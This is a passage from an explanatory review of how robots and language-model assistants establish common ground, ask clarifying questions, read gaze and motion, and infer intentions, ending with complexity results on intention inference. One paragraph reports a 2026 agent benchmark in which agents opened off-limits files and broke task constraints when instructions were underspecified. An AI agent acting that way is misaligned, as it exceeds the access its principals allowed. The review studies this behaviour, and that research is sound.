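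Clark distinguishes personal common ground, which comes from experiences people have had together, from communal common ground, which comes from belonging to the same group, such as dentists or San Franciscans. He argues that chatbots are limited in both because they have no life history and belong to no community except that of English speakers. This claim seems too strong for assistants that keep a memory of earlier conversations. But *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) points out that such a memory is a compressed version of the conversation, which may not preserve what the partners had established. The note "dinner at seven", for example, doesn't record whether the person agreed to seven or the assistant only suggested it.

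### Presentation and acceptance

Grounding is the process by which partners establish that they have understood what was said. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, divide it into two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something for the hearer to consider. In the acceptance phase, the hearer gives evidence of having understood it. The process ends when both partners believe that the hearer has understood well enough for current purposes.

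In one recorded British conversation, a man asks how much time Norman gets off. His partner says "pardon", the man repeats the question, and the partner says "oh" and answers that it is only Friday and Monday. Everything between the first question and that answer belongs to the acceptance phase. Even the answer establishes that the partner has understood only if the man doesn't correct it. In another recording, somebody asks who evaluates a property and hears that the surveyor does. The questioner meant "Who decides the price?" and has to say so, even though the answer seemed to show understanding.

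Clark and Schaefer list five main kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest. Suppose the person tells the robot, "Tom's coming, so we need seven forks."

1. Continued attention: the robot keeps facing the person and shows no sign of trouble.
2. A relevant next contribution: the robot asks where Tom will sit.
3. Acknowledgement: the robot nods or says "Okay".
4. Demonstration: the robot says, "Then I'll have to wash two."
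5. Display: the robot repeats, "Seven forks."

Verbatim repetition comes last because it suits cases such as phone numbers, where every digit matters. For machines, I would put demonstration above it, since a program can repeat a sentence that it has transcribed but not understood. The robot, for example, can't work out that it must wash two forks without comparing seven with the number of clean ones.

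The other person has to hear and understand an acceptance too, which could start another endless series. Clark and Schaefer answer that each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the one before. For example, when one speaker gives a book number as "F six two", the other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the second says "thanks very much" and moves on. The dialogue researcher Traum proposes a simpler rule, under which a response that only refers back to something earlier needs no acknowledgement. Either rule would keep a robot and a person from acknowledging each other's acknowledgements indefinitely.

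### Repair

When a hearer has trouble understanding, the partners need a repair, a move that signals or fixes a misunderstanding. For *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues recorded informal conversations among family and friends in 12 languages, including Argentine Sign Language, from eight language families. In 48.5 hours of conversation, they found 2,053 cases in which a hearer signalled a problem, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

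Three kinds of signal accounted for about 92 per cent of the cases:

- an open request, such as "Huh?", which doesn't say what the problem is;
- a restricted request, such as "How many forks?", which asks about one part;
- a restricted offer, such as "Seven forks?", which proposes an answer and asks for confirmation.

Dingemanse and colleagues conclude that, in all 12 languages they studied, people who need clarification ask the most specific question they can. "Huh?" takes the hearer the least effort, but it usually makes the speaker repeat everything. "Seven forks?" takes the hearer more effort, but the speaker only has to say yes. As a result, the question and the answer together are on average about as long as the utterance they clarify.

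Nobody can observe how specific a hearer could have been, so the evidence for this rule is indirect. When nothing made hearing or attending difficult, the estimated probability of an open request such as "Huh?" was 39 per cent. It rose to 78 per cent when noise interfered with the utterance, as one would expect if people make open requests when they have heard too little to ask anything more specific. If an open request had already failed, the probability that the next request would also be open was only 17 per cent.

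Repair also needs the other person to respond. In the Ubuntu logs, Sarkar and colleagues found that helpers and askers ignored 11 of 36 repair requests (31 per cent) in conversations that made no progress, compared with 17 of 75 (23 per cent) in the others. This difference could easily be chance. Misunderstandings in these logs can be subtle. One helper wrote "try" before a command, and the asker typed "try" into the terminal as well. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to explain the confusion, it missed the cause, despite an error message that there was no command called "try".

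### The Rifts study

Language models can ask clarifying questions such as "Do you mean dinner forks or dessert forks?" *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined how often they do. The researchers took logs of people talking to OpenAI models from WildChat, a public collection, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a human played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn, for example as a clarification, a repair or a follow-up question.

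| Share of turns | User of a model | Model | User of a human assistant | Human assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | 6% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Repair | 18% | – | 3% | – |
| Says more than was asked for | 0% | 45% | – | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues found that users had to correct a model about six times as often as they had to correct a human assistant, though some of that gap may come from the tasks, which differed between the datasets. This is stronger evidence of a problem than the result they emphasise, that models clarify only a third as often as people. That result compares the models with their own users. The human assistants also clarified in 2 per cent of their turns, so the models' low rate doesn't by itself show that they ask too little.

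The difference is larger for follow-up questions, which build on what someone has said instead of clarifying it. Users asked 15.6 times as many as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The models more often answered the user's likely next question before it was asked. This resembles the self-contained answer that Kopp and Krämer criticised in 2021.

Users who had just corrected or restated something were also more likely to do so again. In WildChat, the probability of such a message was 12 per cent at the start of a conversation and 30 per cent immediately after another one. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8 to 32 per cent. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as compounding failure. They may be right, but a hard task or a user who writes vaguely would also produce repeated corrections, even if one did not cause the next.

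They then built a benchmark, Rifts, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. First they trained a small model to predict, from the opening message alone, how the user would behave after the reply. They kept messages for which this forecast was confident and correct, and sorted them into four groups:

- Users who would have to correct the model, as after "I need to remove a heart". The right response is a clarifying question.
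- Users who would need to clear something up, as after "What causes tailbone pain?" Again, the model should ask for clarification.
- Users who would want to build on the answer, as when somebody wants a name for a technical blog. The model should ask a follow-up question.
- Users who would do none of these, as after a precise programming question. The model should simply answer.

The seven models tested, all from 2024 or early 2025, averaged 23 per cent. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini both scored 25 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 27 per cent. The models answered correctly in 96 per cent of the cases where they did not need to ask a question, but asked one in only 2 per cent of the cases where they did.

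Given the sizes of the groups in the test set, a model that never asked anything would score 24 per cent, about what the real models got. One that always asked for clarification would score 50 per cent, although it would be frustrating to use. When the researchers used their forecaster to determine when a small Llama model should ask, its score rose from about 24 to 54 per cent, only slightly better than always asking. Rifts therefore shows convincingly that these models hardly ever took the initiative, but it is a poor guide to how often a good partner would. For example, answering a question about tailbone pain with a list of common causes scores zero on Rifts, although it is a reasonable first reply.

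### Requests that arrive in pieces

If a model doesn't ask for missing information, the user may still provide it later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use information that arrives this way. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code, into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

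In one example, a user first asks how long Jay will take to prepare for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, and finally that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will calculate three hours. But eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. The model has to abandon its first answer to reach the correct one.

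The 15 models averaged about 90 per cent when they received the whole instruction at once and 65 per cent when they received it in pieces. Performance fell even in two-turn conversations. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse than with the whole instruction, but their results varied much more from one attempt to the next. Laban and colleagues found that models guessed at missing details, proposed complete solutions too early and then relied too heavily on those solutions.

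*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that Laban and colleagues' simulated users were unusually passive, handing over the next piece of information without correcting the model's wrong assumptions. A person would take the lack of correction as evidence that the assumptions were right. Real users do correct models, as the 18 per cent repair rate in the Rifts logs shows. A system that rewrote the user's input to make the intention explicit recovered much of the lost performance. However, the simulated users always eventually supplied everything the model needed, and real users may not.

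Clarifying questions only partly make up for missing information. In a coding experiment in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini solved 36.4 per cent of incomplete tasks without asking questions, 46.8 per cent after one question and 51.3 per cent after about four, still well below its score on the complete tasks. One reason is that the questions were based on differences between the model's draft solutions. If two wrong drafts differ only in how they treat an empty list, the question will be about empty lists, not the mistake both drafts share.

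The newest results concern agents, which can do damage before anyone corrects them. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks and made the goal, context or constraints of each one ambiguous or left them out. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses (the software that assembles what the model sees and runs its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

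Unclear goals lowered the share of completed tasks by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask and nobody replied. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2 points, but the share of runs that kept to the constraints fell by 73 points. For example, agents opened files that were off limits while completing the task. This standard is severe because in some versions nobody had told the agents the rule.

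Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete task. By this estimate, answers would have let agents finish much of the unfinished work but would have prevented few of the rule violations. Agents broke far fewer rules when they had complete instructions, so the likely explanation is that they seldom asked questions in the runs where they went on to break one. Instructions that lack a prohibition can still seem complete, so the omission is harder to notice than a missing goal.

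### When a question is worth its cost

A partner should ask when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of interrupting. Mirsky and colleagues describe this as an established approach in research on agents. As a formula, the rule is to ask if

Σ P(r) · max E[U(a) | r] − max E[U(a)] > c.

Here r is a possible answer, a is an action, U is how good the outcome would be, and c is the cost of asking. The sum runs over the possible answers, and each "max" picks the best available action. The first term is how well things should go if the robot hears the answer before it acts, and the second is how well they should go if it acts on its best guess.

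Suppose that a question causes the person 2 points of annoyance and that the person always knows the answer. The gain from asking is then the probability that the robot's best guess is wrong, multiplied by the harm the mistake would cause.

| Request | Chance that the best guess is wrong | Cost of a mistake | Expected gain from asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forks for the main course | 2% | 10 | 0.2 | act |
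| "The small plates", of which there are two sets | 45% | 10 | 4.5 | ask |
| Sauce for a guest with a nut allergy | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | ask |

Over an evening with eight requests of the first kind and one each of the others, a robot that never asks loses an expected 26.1 points, 20 of them because of the sauce. One that always asks loses 20 points in annoyance, and one that follows the rule loses 5.6. On an evening with ten easy requests, the robot that never asks loses only 2 points, while the one that always asks still loses 20.

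The sauce example also shows why uncertainty alone is a poor basis for deciding when to ask. Under BALI, the cooking robot's method, the robot asks when its uncertainty is high enough. With two possible sauces and a 2 per cent chance of error, its uncertainty would be only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, so with a penalty of 0.5 the robot would pour the sauce without asking.

Questions are less useful when the answers are unreliable. If the person is distracted and names the right set of small plates only 70 per cent of the time, asking reduces the expected loss from 4.5 to 3 points. This saves 1.5 points, which is less than the penalty for asking, so the robot should take its best guess. A question is useless if no answer would change what the robot does, for instance if it can easily carry both sets.

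Specific questions also take less of the person's time. Holding up one set of plates and asking "These?" is quicker than asking "Which plates do you mean?", so the human preference for specific repairs makes more questions worth asking. Common ground reduces the need for questions. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from the 1960s in which pairs described unfamiliar patterns over the telephone. As pairs develop shared names for things, they need fewer words and fewer clarifications. Partners can therefore ask few questions because they understand each other well or because one of them isn't checking, and only the number of later repairs shows which is the case.

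### Why models answer instead of asking

Developers often train a model by rewarding single replies that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. This could discourage questions, because a question helps only after the user has answered it. For the small plates, a guess is right 55 per cent of the time, while asking "Which set?" brings no plates. Someone who rates only the first reply will probably prefer the guess, but someone who rates the whole exchange should prefer the question, because asking loses 2 points and guessing loses 4.5 on average.

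The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. Shaikh and colleagues note that other researchers have criticised reward models for favouring long responses, which fits the finding that models said more than the user asked for in 45 per cent of turns. But they also cite a finding that models tend to follow instructions even without training to do so, probably because the text they learn from includes many articles full of instructions. In that case, rewards for single replies would strengthen an existing tendency. Another possible cause is that models are poor at judging what a user knows.

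Developers can apparently change how often an agent asks for clarification without retraining it. The small Llama model began asking when a prompt told it to, so it had the ability but didn't use it by default. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, how often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one on ratings of single replies and the other on the outcomes of whole conversations, and compare how often each asks for clarification and how often users have to correct it. Shaikh and colleagues cite several projects from 2023 and 2024 that fine-tuned models to ask for clarification, and suggest using their own forecaster to supply rewards. Any reward would have to include a penalty for interrupting, because a model trained only to score well on Rifts could get half the marks by asking for clarification every time.

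## How do gaze, movement and timing show intentions?

A guest who wants the salt may look at it, reach for it, or just say "Could you pass the…" A robot at the table should be able to infer what the guest wants. The guest will also draw conclusions from how the robot's arm moves and how long it takes to answer, even if its designers didn't intend either as a signal.

### Looking at the same thing together

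Joint attention means that two parties attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other is doing so. Two strangers on a railway platform who both look at the departure board are only looking at the same thing. If the board shows a cancellation and they exchange a glance, their attention becomes joint, and one can say "Typical" and be understood.

Suppose the person in the kitchen looks at a pan that is about to boil over, and the robot follows the person's gaze to the pan. The two share joint attention only once the person glances at the robot and sees it facing the pan. The pan is then common ground, and the person can say "Turn it down" without explaining what "it" is.

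Engineers have worked mostly on getting robots to follow a person's gaze. In *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, a survey of humanoid robots, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) cite a review of these systems. Many depend on controlled surroundings, and their developers rarely report response times. Speed matters for joint attention because a person who has already looked away won't see the robot turn towards the object.

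A robot can also direct a person's attention. Nguyen and colleagues describe an experiment with robot gestures in which touching an object or holding it up was particularly effective in helping people identify it. Lee and colleagues point out that gaze and gesture can also show whom a speaker is addressing. The robot needs to know this if there are two guests in the kitchen when somebody asks for the forks.

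### Predicting a reach

If a robot and a person are both taking things from a table, the robot should know which object the person is about to grab. Nguyen and colleagues report that a system that combined three cues to predict this improved accuracy by 85 per cent over the best single cue, with an average prediction time of 2.69 milliseconds.

They come from Hernandez-Cruz, Zhang and Youcef-Toumi (2024), in *Bayesian Intention for Enhanced Human Robot Collaboration*. Somebody making a bowl of cereal reaches for a cereal box, a banana or a milk jug, which stand about 30 centimetres apart. A camera supplies the three cues:

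- head direction: the angle between where the head points and the line from the nose to each object;
- hand direction: whether the palm faces down, as for picking something up from above, or sideways, as for gripping a jug;
- hand movement: the angle between the hand's motion and the line from the wrist to each object.

The system starts with equal probabilities for the three objects and updates them with Bayes' rule at each time step, as in inverse planning. But it relies on how often each combination of cues goes with each object, which it learned from 20 recorded reaches, rather than calculating what a rational person would do. The researchers tested it on 10 more reaches.

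| Cues used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hand movement | 31% |
| Head direction | 43% |
| Hand direction | 48% |
| All three | 90% |

The 85 per cent improvement is relative to the best single cue and amounts to 41 percentage points. Guessing among three objects would score about 33 per cent, so hand movement alone was useless here. The cues work better together because they fail in different situations. The direction of the palm can rule out the milk jug, which is too big to grip from above, but people pick up the cereal box either way. Some mistakes remained, such as when a hand moving from the milk to the cereal seemed to be heading for the banana.

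The 2.69 milliseconds must be computing time, not how soon the system recognises the target after the hand starts moving, because the camera took only 30 pictures a second, or one every 33 milliseconds. For avoiding a collision, it matters more how early in a reach the prediction becomes reliable, which neither figure shows. The test also used only ten reaches for three well-separated objects, so the results may not hold for objects packed close together, such as cutlery in a drawer.

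In a demonstration, a robot arm used the predictions to keep out of the person's way. It treated the space between the person's wrist and the predicted target as an obstacle and planned its movement around it. If the person was reaching for the milk, the robot fetched something else.

### Estimating what somebody has noticed

The same survey says that another system's estimates of what people knew matched their own answers about 55 to 75 per cent of the time. Kolb and Feigh (2024) tested the system in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, where 30 people played a cooking game with a simulated robot and saw only the nearby area in front of their character. Every 30 seconds the game stopped and players answered multiple-choice questions such as "Where is the closest tomato?" The system was scored on predicting these answers, not the players' intentions, and near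 misses on questions about location earned half a point.

It did this by tracking which objects had been in the player's view and assuming that the player noticed and remembered all of them. That assumption seems to have been the mistake. Changes usually came into view soon enough, but the players didn't always notice or remember them. The system's scores were almost identical to the players' own scores when the researchers compared their answers with the true state of the game, so it would have done about as well by assuming that the players knew everything. GPT-4, working from the same record of what each player had seen, did about as well as hand-written rules.

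Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) moved the problem to a simulated house in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*. A person came home to find that most objects had moved, and a robot followed the person from room to room, estimating where they now thought each object was. Head direction was unreliable at that distance, so the robot used the direction of the shoulders and hips. Its estimates were off by an average of 36 centimetres per object, which is small in a house but could be the difference between two drawers.

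Tracking the person's view helped more here than in the cooking game, because the person started out wrong about so many things. But the simulated person had perfect perception and updated their beliefs by the same method as the robot, so the test left out the lapses of attention and memory that had apparently caused the trouble with real players. The robot also used its estimates to tell the person about misplaced objects they would need, for example to cook. With the method Kolb and colleagues preferred, 77 per cent of the objects it mentioned were relevant, but it mentioned only 41 per cent of those it should have.

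### Predictable and legible motion

When the robot reaches for one of two cups, the person beside it makes similar inferences. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion, which an observer would expect if they already knew the goal, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early and confidently. Similarly, people write their diaries in the handwriting their friends would expect, but write more carefully when somebody else has to read a note.

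The most predictable path is the one with the lowest cost, for instance the shortest. To find the most legible path, the robot needs a model of what the observer infers. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the probability of a goal G, after the hand has moved from its start S to a point Q, as

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G)).

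Here C is the cost of the path so far and V is the lowest possible cost of getting from a point to the goal. A goal becomes less probable the more of a detour the path would be on the way to it. The legibility of a whole movement is the probability of the true goal G*, averaged over time:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

The weight f(t) is higher near the beginning of the movement, when the observer most needs the information. One choice is f(t) = T − t, the time remaining in a movement of duration T.

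Suppose two cups stand 40 centimetres in front of the robot's hand, one 10 centimetres left of centre and the other 10 centimetres right. The robot's target is the right-hand cup. Every 5 centimetres of movement adds a penalty of 1, and the observer starts out undecided. The hand can go straight to the cup or swing out to the right first.

| Distance forward | Sideways position, straight path | Probability of the right-hand cup | Sideways position, curved path | Probability of the right-hand cup |
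|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 2.5 cm | 0.58 | 10 cm | 0.77 |
| 20 cm | 5 cm | 0.71 | 12.5 cm | 0.88 |
| 30 cm | 7.5 cm | 0.88 | 12.5 cm | 0.95 |

After a quarter of the straight path, the observer can still do little better than guess the robot's target. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the three points, the straight path has a legibility of 0.67 and the curved one 0.84, although the curved one is about 9 per cent longer. Nobody has to program the robot to exaggerate, because exaggeration results from maximising legibility. If the robot were reaching for a third cup in the middle, the straight path would be the most legible, since any bend would suggest one of the other cups.

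The formula can also exaggerate the motion too much. With two goals and the cost function that Dragan and Srinivasa used, swinging further out always raises the score, so the ideal path would be infinitely long. A real observer would eventually decide that the robot was broken or had a different goal. The researchers therefore limited the cost of the path. *Generating Legible Motion* (2013) reports tests in which exaggeration within the limit made the goal clearer, while exaggeration beyond it made people less confident about what the robot was doing.

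### What happened when people watched

In an online experiment by Dragan and Srinivasa, 432 people watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, legible movements averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random answers would have averaged 2.5. The difference between legible and predictable movements was statistically significant but small.

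Other participants first imagined how the character would move and then rated how well the video matched. They rated the direct path the best match for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to avoid knocking over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. So a designer can't assume that people expect a robot to take the shortest path.

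*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) provides the stronger evidence. In the study, 18 people prepared tea orders with the real robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one it was reaching for and collect the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, people recognised the goal 33 per cent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. The type of motion made no difference when the cups were far apart, because the direct path already made the goal clear enough.

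The whole task did not become significantly faster. Some people recognised the cup early but then looked back at the robot to make sure, which used up some of the time they had gained. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible version. They also tended to rate it as more predictable, although it was less direct. In a follow-up, 16 people watched the movements without having to infer a goal, and they chose the direct path as the one they had expected about 70 per cent of the time. People who find a movement helpful seem to conclude afterwards that it was natural.

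The evidence is mixed on whether legible motion makes people feel safer. The tea study found no difference in felt safety between legible and predictable motion, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that understanding a robot's movements does not necessarily make people feel safer. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites later work that links legible motion to perceived safety, comfort and trust. The tea study had only eighteen participants and could have missed a modest effect, so it is weak evidence that there is none.

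Researchers still use the 2013 score, but they increasingly train models to produce legible motion instead of calculating each path from the formula. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises one such model because it ignores how ambiguous the scene is, leaving a person to set the amount of exaggeration by hand. In some scenes, such as two forks lying side by side, no movement can make the robot's goal clear. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that the robot give way or ask in such cases.

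### What people read into a robot

The tea study included a third kind of movement, from a standard planner that tries random arm positions until it finds a path without collisions. The researchers picked its least legible paths, so the comparison exaggerates how confusing such planners usually are. People said that the robot "tricked me", that it was searching before it chose, or that it had a mind of its own. A couple rated this version the most intelligent of the three.

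Only the legible version modelled what the observer would think. Yet people gave the two versions nearly the same rating for whether the robot could reason about how to make its goal easier to predict (5.27 out of 7 for the legible version and 5.11 for the predictable one). As with the virtual child Sam, people's impressions are weak evidence of how the machine works, but they do affect what people do next. Someone who thinks the robot is playing tricks will watch it instead of making the tea.

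Appearance can mislead people too. Suppose a robot has a face with two large eyes, but its only camera is in its chest. A person who holds a fork with egg on it up to the robot's face and sees the eyes turn towards it will assume that the robot has seen the egg and that their attention is joint. Similarly, a natural-sounding voice can suggest that a machine hears hesitation when it receives only a transcript. But looking human doesn't guarantee trust. Nguyen and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants trusted a robot arm more than a humanoid, and they cite a review which found that a human-like appearance does not consistently make people's trust match a system's reliability. Giving a household robot eyes that move only when its camera does would be a sensible precaution.

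### Gaps, overlaps and "mm-hm"

In conversation, people have to signal when they have finished as well as what they mean. The gap between speakers' turns is typically about a fifth of a second. Planning even a single word takes longer than that, so listeners must start preparing their answer while the other person is still talking. They must also predict when the turn will end, using grammar, intonation and gaze. Sometimes they start slightly early, and the voices briefly overlap without anybody minding.

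Other overlaps are deliberate. A listener says "mm-hm" or "yeah" in the middle of a story to show that they are following and that the speaker can go on, not to take over. Researchers call these short signals backchannels. A robot that stops talking at every "mm-hm" treats encouragement as an interruption. If the robot never gives backchannels itself, a person giving it long instructions may stop to ask whether it is still listening.

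Many voice assistants have used a simpler rule of answering after a set length of silence, but no length works well. Suppose somebody says "Bring the forks and…", thinks for 0.8 seconds and adds "the small plates". A robot that waits half a second will leave without hearing about the plates, while one that waits a full second will hear the whole request but take about five times as long as a person to start every reply.

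A delay can also change the meaning of an answer. As Mathur and colleagues noted, a slightly longer pause may indicate reluctance. Suppose one guest in five would rather not help, and a long pause precedes "Sure" in 40 per cent of reluctant answers and 10 per cent of willing ones. After a long pause, the probability that the guest is reluctant rises from 20 to 50 per cent. But if this guest pauses before 30 per cent of willing answers, perhaps because they are speaking a second language, the probability is only 25 per cent. To interpret the pause, the robot would have to know how the guest normally talks. It should also consider its own pauses, because a robot that needs two seconds to process "Could you get the forks?" may sound reluctant.

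Newer speech models, called full-duplex models, process the user's speech as it arrives, so they don't have to wait for silence. Full-Duplex-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether such models wait through a speaker's pauses, signal that they are listening, take their turn promptly and cope with interruptions. Moshi, an open model from the French laboratory Kyutai, replied quickly when the user had finished, but it also started talking in nearly every pause the user made before finishing. Google's Gemini Live interrupted much less often but took longer to reply. These were early systems, and a model that listens all the time can in principle learn to tell a pause from the end of a turn.

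Lee and colleagues note that most research on what utterances are meant to do covers two people with a single topic or task. Intentions are harder to infer in a group, where turns are less orderly and voices overlap. At a dinner for six, one guest may say "Could you pass the…" while two others are talking, and the robot has to work out from a glance or an outstretched hand whether the request was meant for it.

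## Is inferring intentions computationally intractable?

Researchers disagree about how hard it is to interpret a gesture such as an outstretched hand. Some neuroscientists hold that we read intentions directly from people's actions, using the same brain mechanisms that control our own movements, which would leave almost nothing to calculate. The linguist Stephen Levinson and others object that any action fits an indefinite number of intentions, and that logic can't tell an observer which one is right, however much the observer calculates.

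*Intentional communication* (van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues, 2011) argues that the difficulty of inferring intentions depends on the situation, and uses mathematics to find out which features of the situation matter. A thumbs-up can mean "move up" or "let him live", and even when it means "OK", the person could be agreeing to dinner or to a deal, so nobody can tell the intention from the gesture alone. But people usually understand each other quickly, so the task can't be impossible.

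### Why long lists are not always a problem

Suppose the robot considers ten things that the person in the kitchen might want, such as forks, a closed window or more room to walk. The person may want any number of them at once, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. With 30 possible goals, there are more than a billion. A robot that checked a million combinations per second would need about 18 minutes for 30 goals and about 36,000 years for 60. A robot a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more goals in the same time.

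This is exponential growth. If the number of steps grew only with the cube of the number of goals, 60 goals would take 216,000 steps, or less than a quarter of a second. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.

A huge number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem intractable. There are more than 10⁸¹ ways to line up 60 guests, but anyone can put them in order of age without trying them all. A problem is intractable only if no fast method can solve it, and for many problems the best available evidence of that is a proof that they are NP-hard.

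NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can quickly check a proposed solution. In the clique problem, for example, one might have to decide whether any 20 of 60 guests all know each other. If somebody names 20 people, we only have to check 190 pairs. But there are over four quadrillion groups of 20, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every guest list. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem can be solved by a fast method.

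### The Receiver and Sender problems

van Rooij and colleagues extended inverse planning, the method of reasoning backwards from actions to goals, to cover communication. They distinguish instrumental goals, which people achieve by acting, from communicative goals, which they want somebody to recognise. The person with the plates has the instrumental goals of reaching the dining room and not stepping on the dog, and the communicative goal of getting the robot to understand that forks are needed.

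In the Receiver problem, an observer knows how likely each action is under each combination of goals and how actions change the world. The observer sees a series of actions and states of the world and has to find the combination of communicative goals that best explains them. Formally, the answer is

g_C = argmax Pr(G_C = g | A = a, S = s),

where a stands for the observed actions, s for the observed states and G_C for the possible communicative goals. "Argmax" picks the combination g with the highest probability. If every combination has a probability of zero, the receiver reports that there is no plausible interpretation.

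The Sender problem is to choose actions that serve the instrumental goals and also lead the receiver to the right communicative goals:

a = argmax Pr(A = a′ | G_I = g_I), provided that Receiver(a, s) = g_C.

Here g_I is the sender's instrumental goals, a′ ranges over the possible action sequences, and s is the most likely result of the chosen sequence. If the robot is carrying a tray and wants to convey that there are only five clean forks, it could free one hand and hold up five fingers. This would be efficient, but the person might take it to mean "five minutes". The robot therefore has to simulate the person's interpretation before it acts.

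### Turning a guest list into a mind

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that the Receiver problem is NP-hard by showing how to translate any clique problem into it. One clique problem is whether any three of six guests all know each other.

1. Create nine yes-or-no goals in three blocks of three. Each block has eight possible settings, so it can serve as a code for one of the six guests.
2. Create two actions that are possible only if the three coded guests are in ascending order, which prevents anyone from appearing twice.
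3. Create three more actions, one for each pair of blocks, that are possible only if those two guests know each other.
4. Tell the receiver that all five actions have occurred.

A combination of goals can explain these actions only if it represents three guests who all know each other. The receiver therefore either finds such a trio or, by reporting that there is no plausible interpretation, shows that none exists. Translating the clique problem into the Receiver problem is quick for groups of any size, so a fast method for the Receiver problem would also solve the clique problem quickly. The Sender problem is also NP-hard, because a sender that can convey any goals in this setting has found a group of guests who all know each other.

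This proof assumes a finite list of goals and a receiver who knows all the relevant probabilities. So inferring intentions can be hard even with complete common ground and without the indefinitely many intentions that Levinson's argument depends on. But the proof uses goals that nobody has, such as carrying plates to encode a guest list.

### When the problems become manageable

A problem that is intractable in general can still be easy to solve when certain features of the input are small. Computer scientists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where k measures those features, n is the size of the whole input and c is a constant. Even if f grows very fast, the running time stays manageable while k is small.

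van Rooij and colleagues examined the number of instrumental goals, the number of communicative goals, the length of the action sequence and the clarity of the signal. A signal is clear if the best interpretation has a high probability. They report these results:

| What the situation guarantees | Receiver tractable? | Sender tractable? |
|---|---|---|
| Few instrumental goals | no | no |
| Few communicative goals | no | no |
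| A clear signal | no | no |
| Few goals of both kinds | yes | no |
| Few instrumental goals and a clear signal | yes | no |
| Few goals of both kinds and a short action sequence | yes | yes |
| Few instrumental goals, a clear signal and a short action sequence | yes | unknown |

With three possible instrumental goals and two communicative ones, the robot has to consider only 32 combinations, however many objects are in the kitchen.

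The reason a receiver needs a limit on instrumental goals is less obvious, since it isn't trying to identify them. Suppose the robot only wants to know whether the person is asking for forks, and considers both answers equally likely. The person glances at the drawer, which they would do with probability 0.9 if they were asking and 0.1 if they weren't. The probability of a request is then 0.9. But there is a clock above the drawer, and someone who wants to know the time would glance that way with probability 0.9 whether or not they were asking for forks. If there is an even chance that the person wants to know the time, the probability of a request is only 0.64. To calculate this, the robot had to average over two cases, and every further instrumental goal that might explain the glance doubles the number of cases. With 30 such goals, it would have to sum over more than a billion cases to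 decide whether the person is asking for forks.

For the same reason, a clear signal doesn't help by itself. The problem remains NP-hard even if there is only one communicative goal and the right answer has a probability of 99.9 per cent, because the robot may have to do the whole calculation to find that answer. The person can make the problem easier by putting down the plates, turning to the robot and pointing at the drawer, because the robot can then see that they are only communicating and doesn't have to consider other goals.

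The claim that a clear signal is enough once there are few instrumental goals seems too optimistic if there are many communicative goals. Suppose that in the clique example there is exactly one group whose members all know each other. There are then no instrumental goals, and the signal is as clear as possible, because the observed actions have only one possible explanation, with a probability of 1. But the receiver still has to find that group to interpret the signal, which can be hard, just as a sudoku can be hard even though it has only one solution. A safer condition is that there are few goals of both kinds.

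### Why sending is harder

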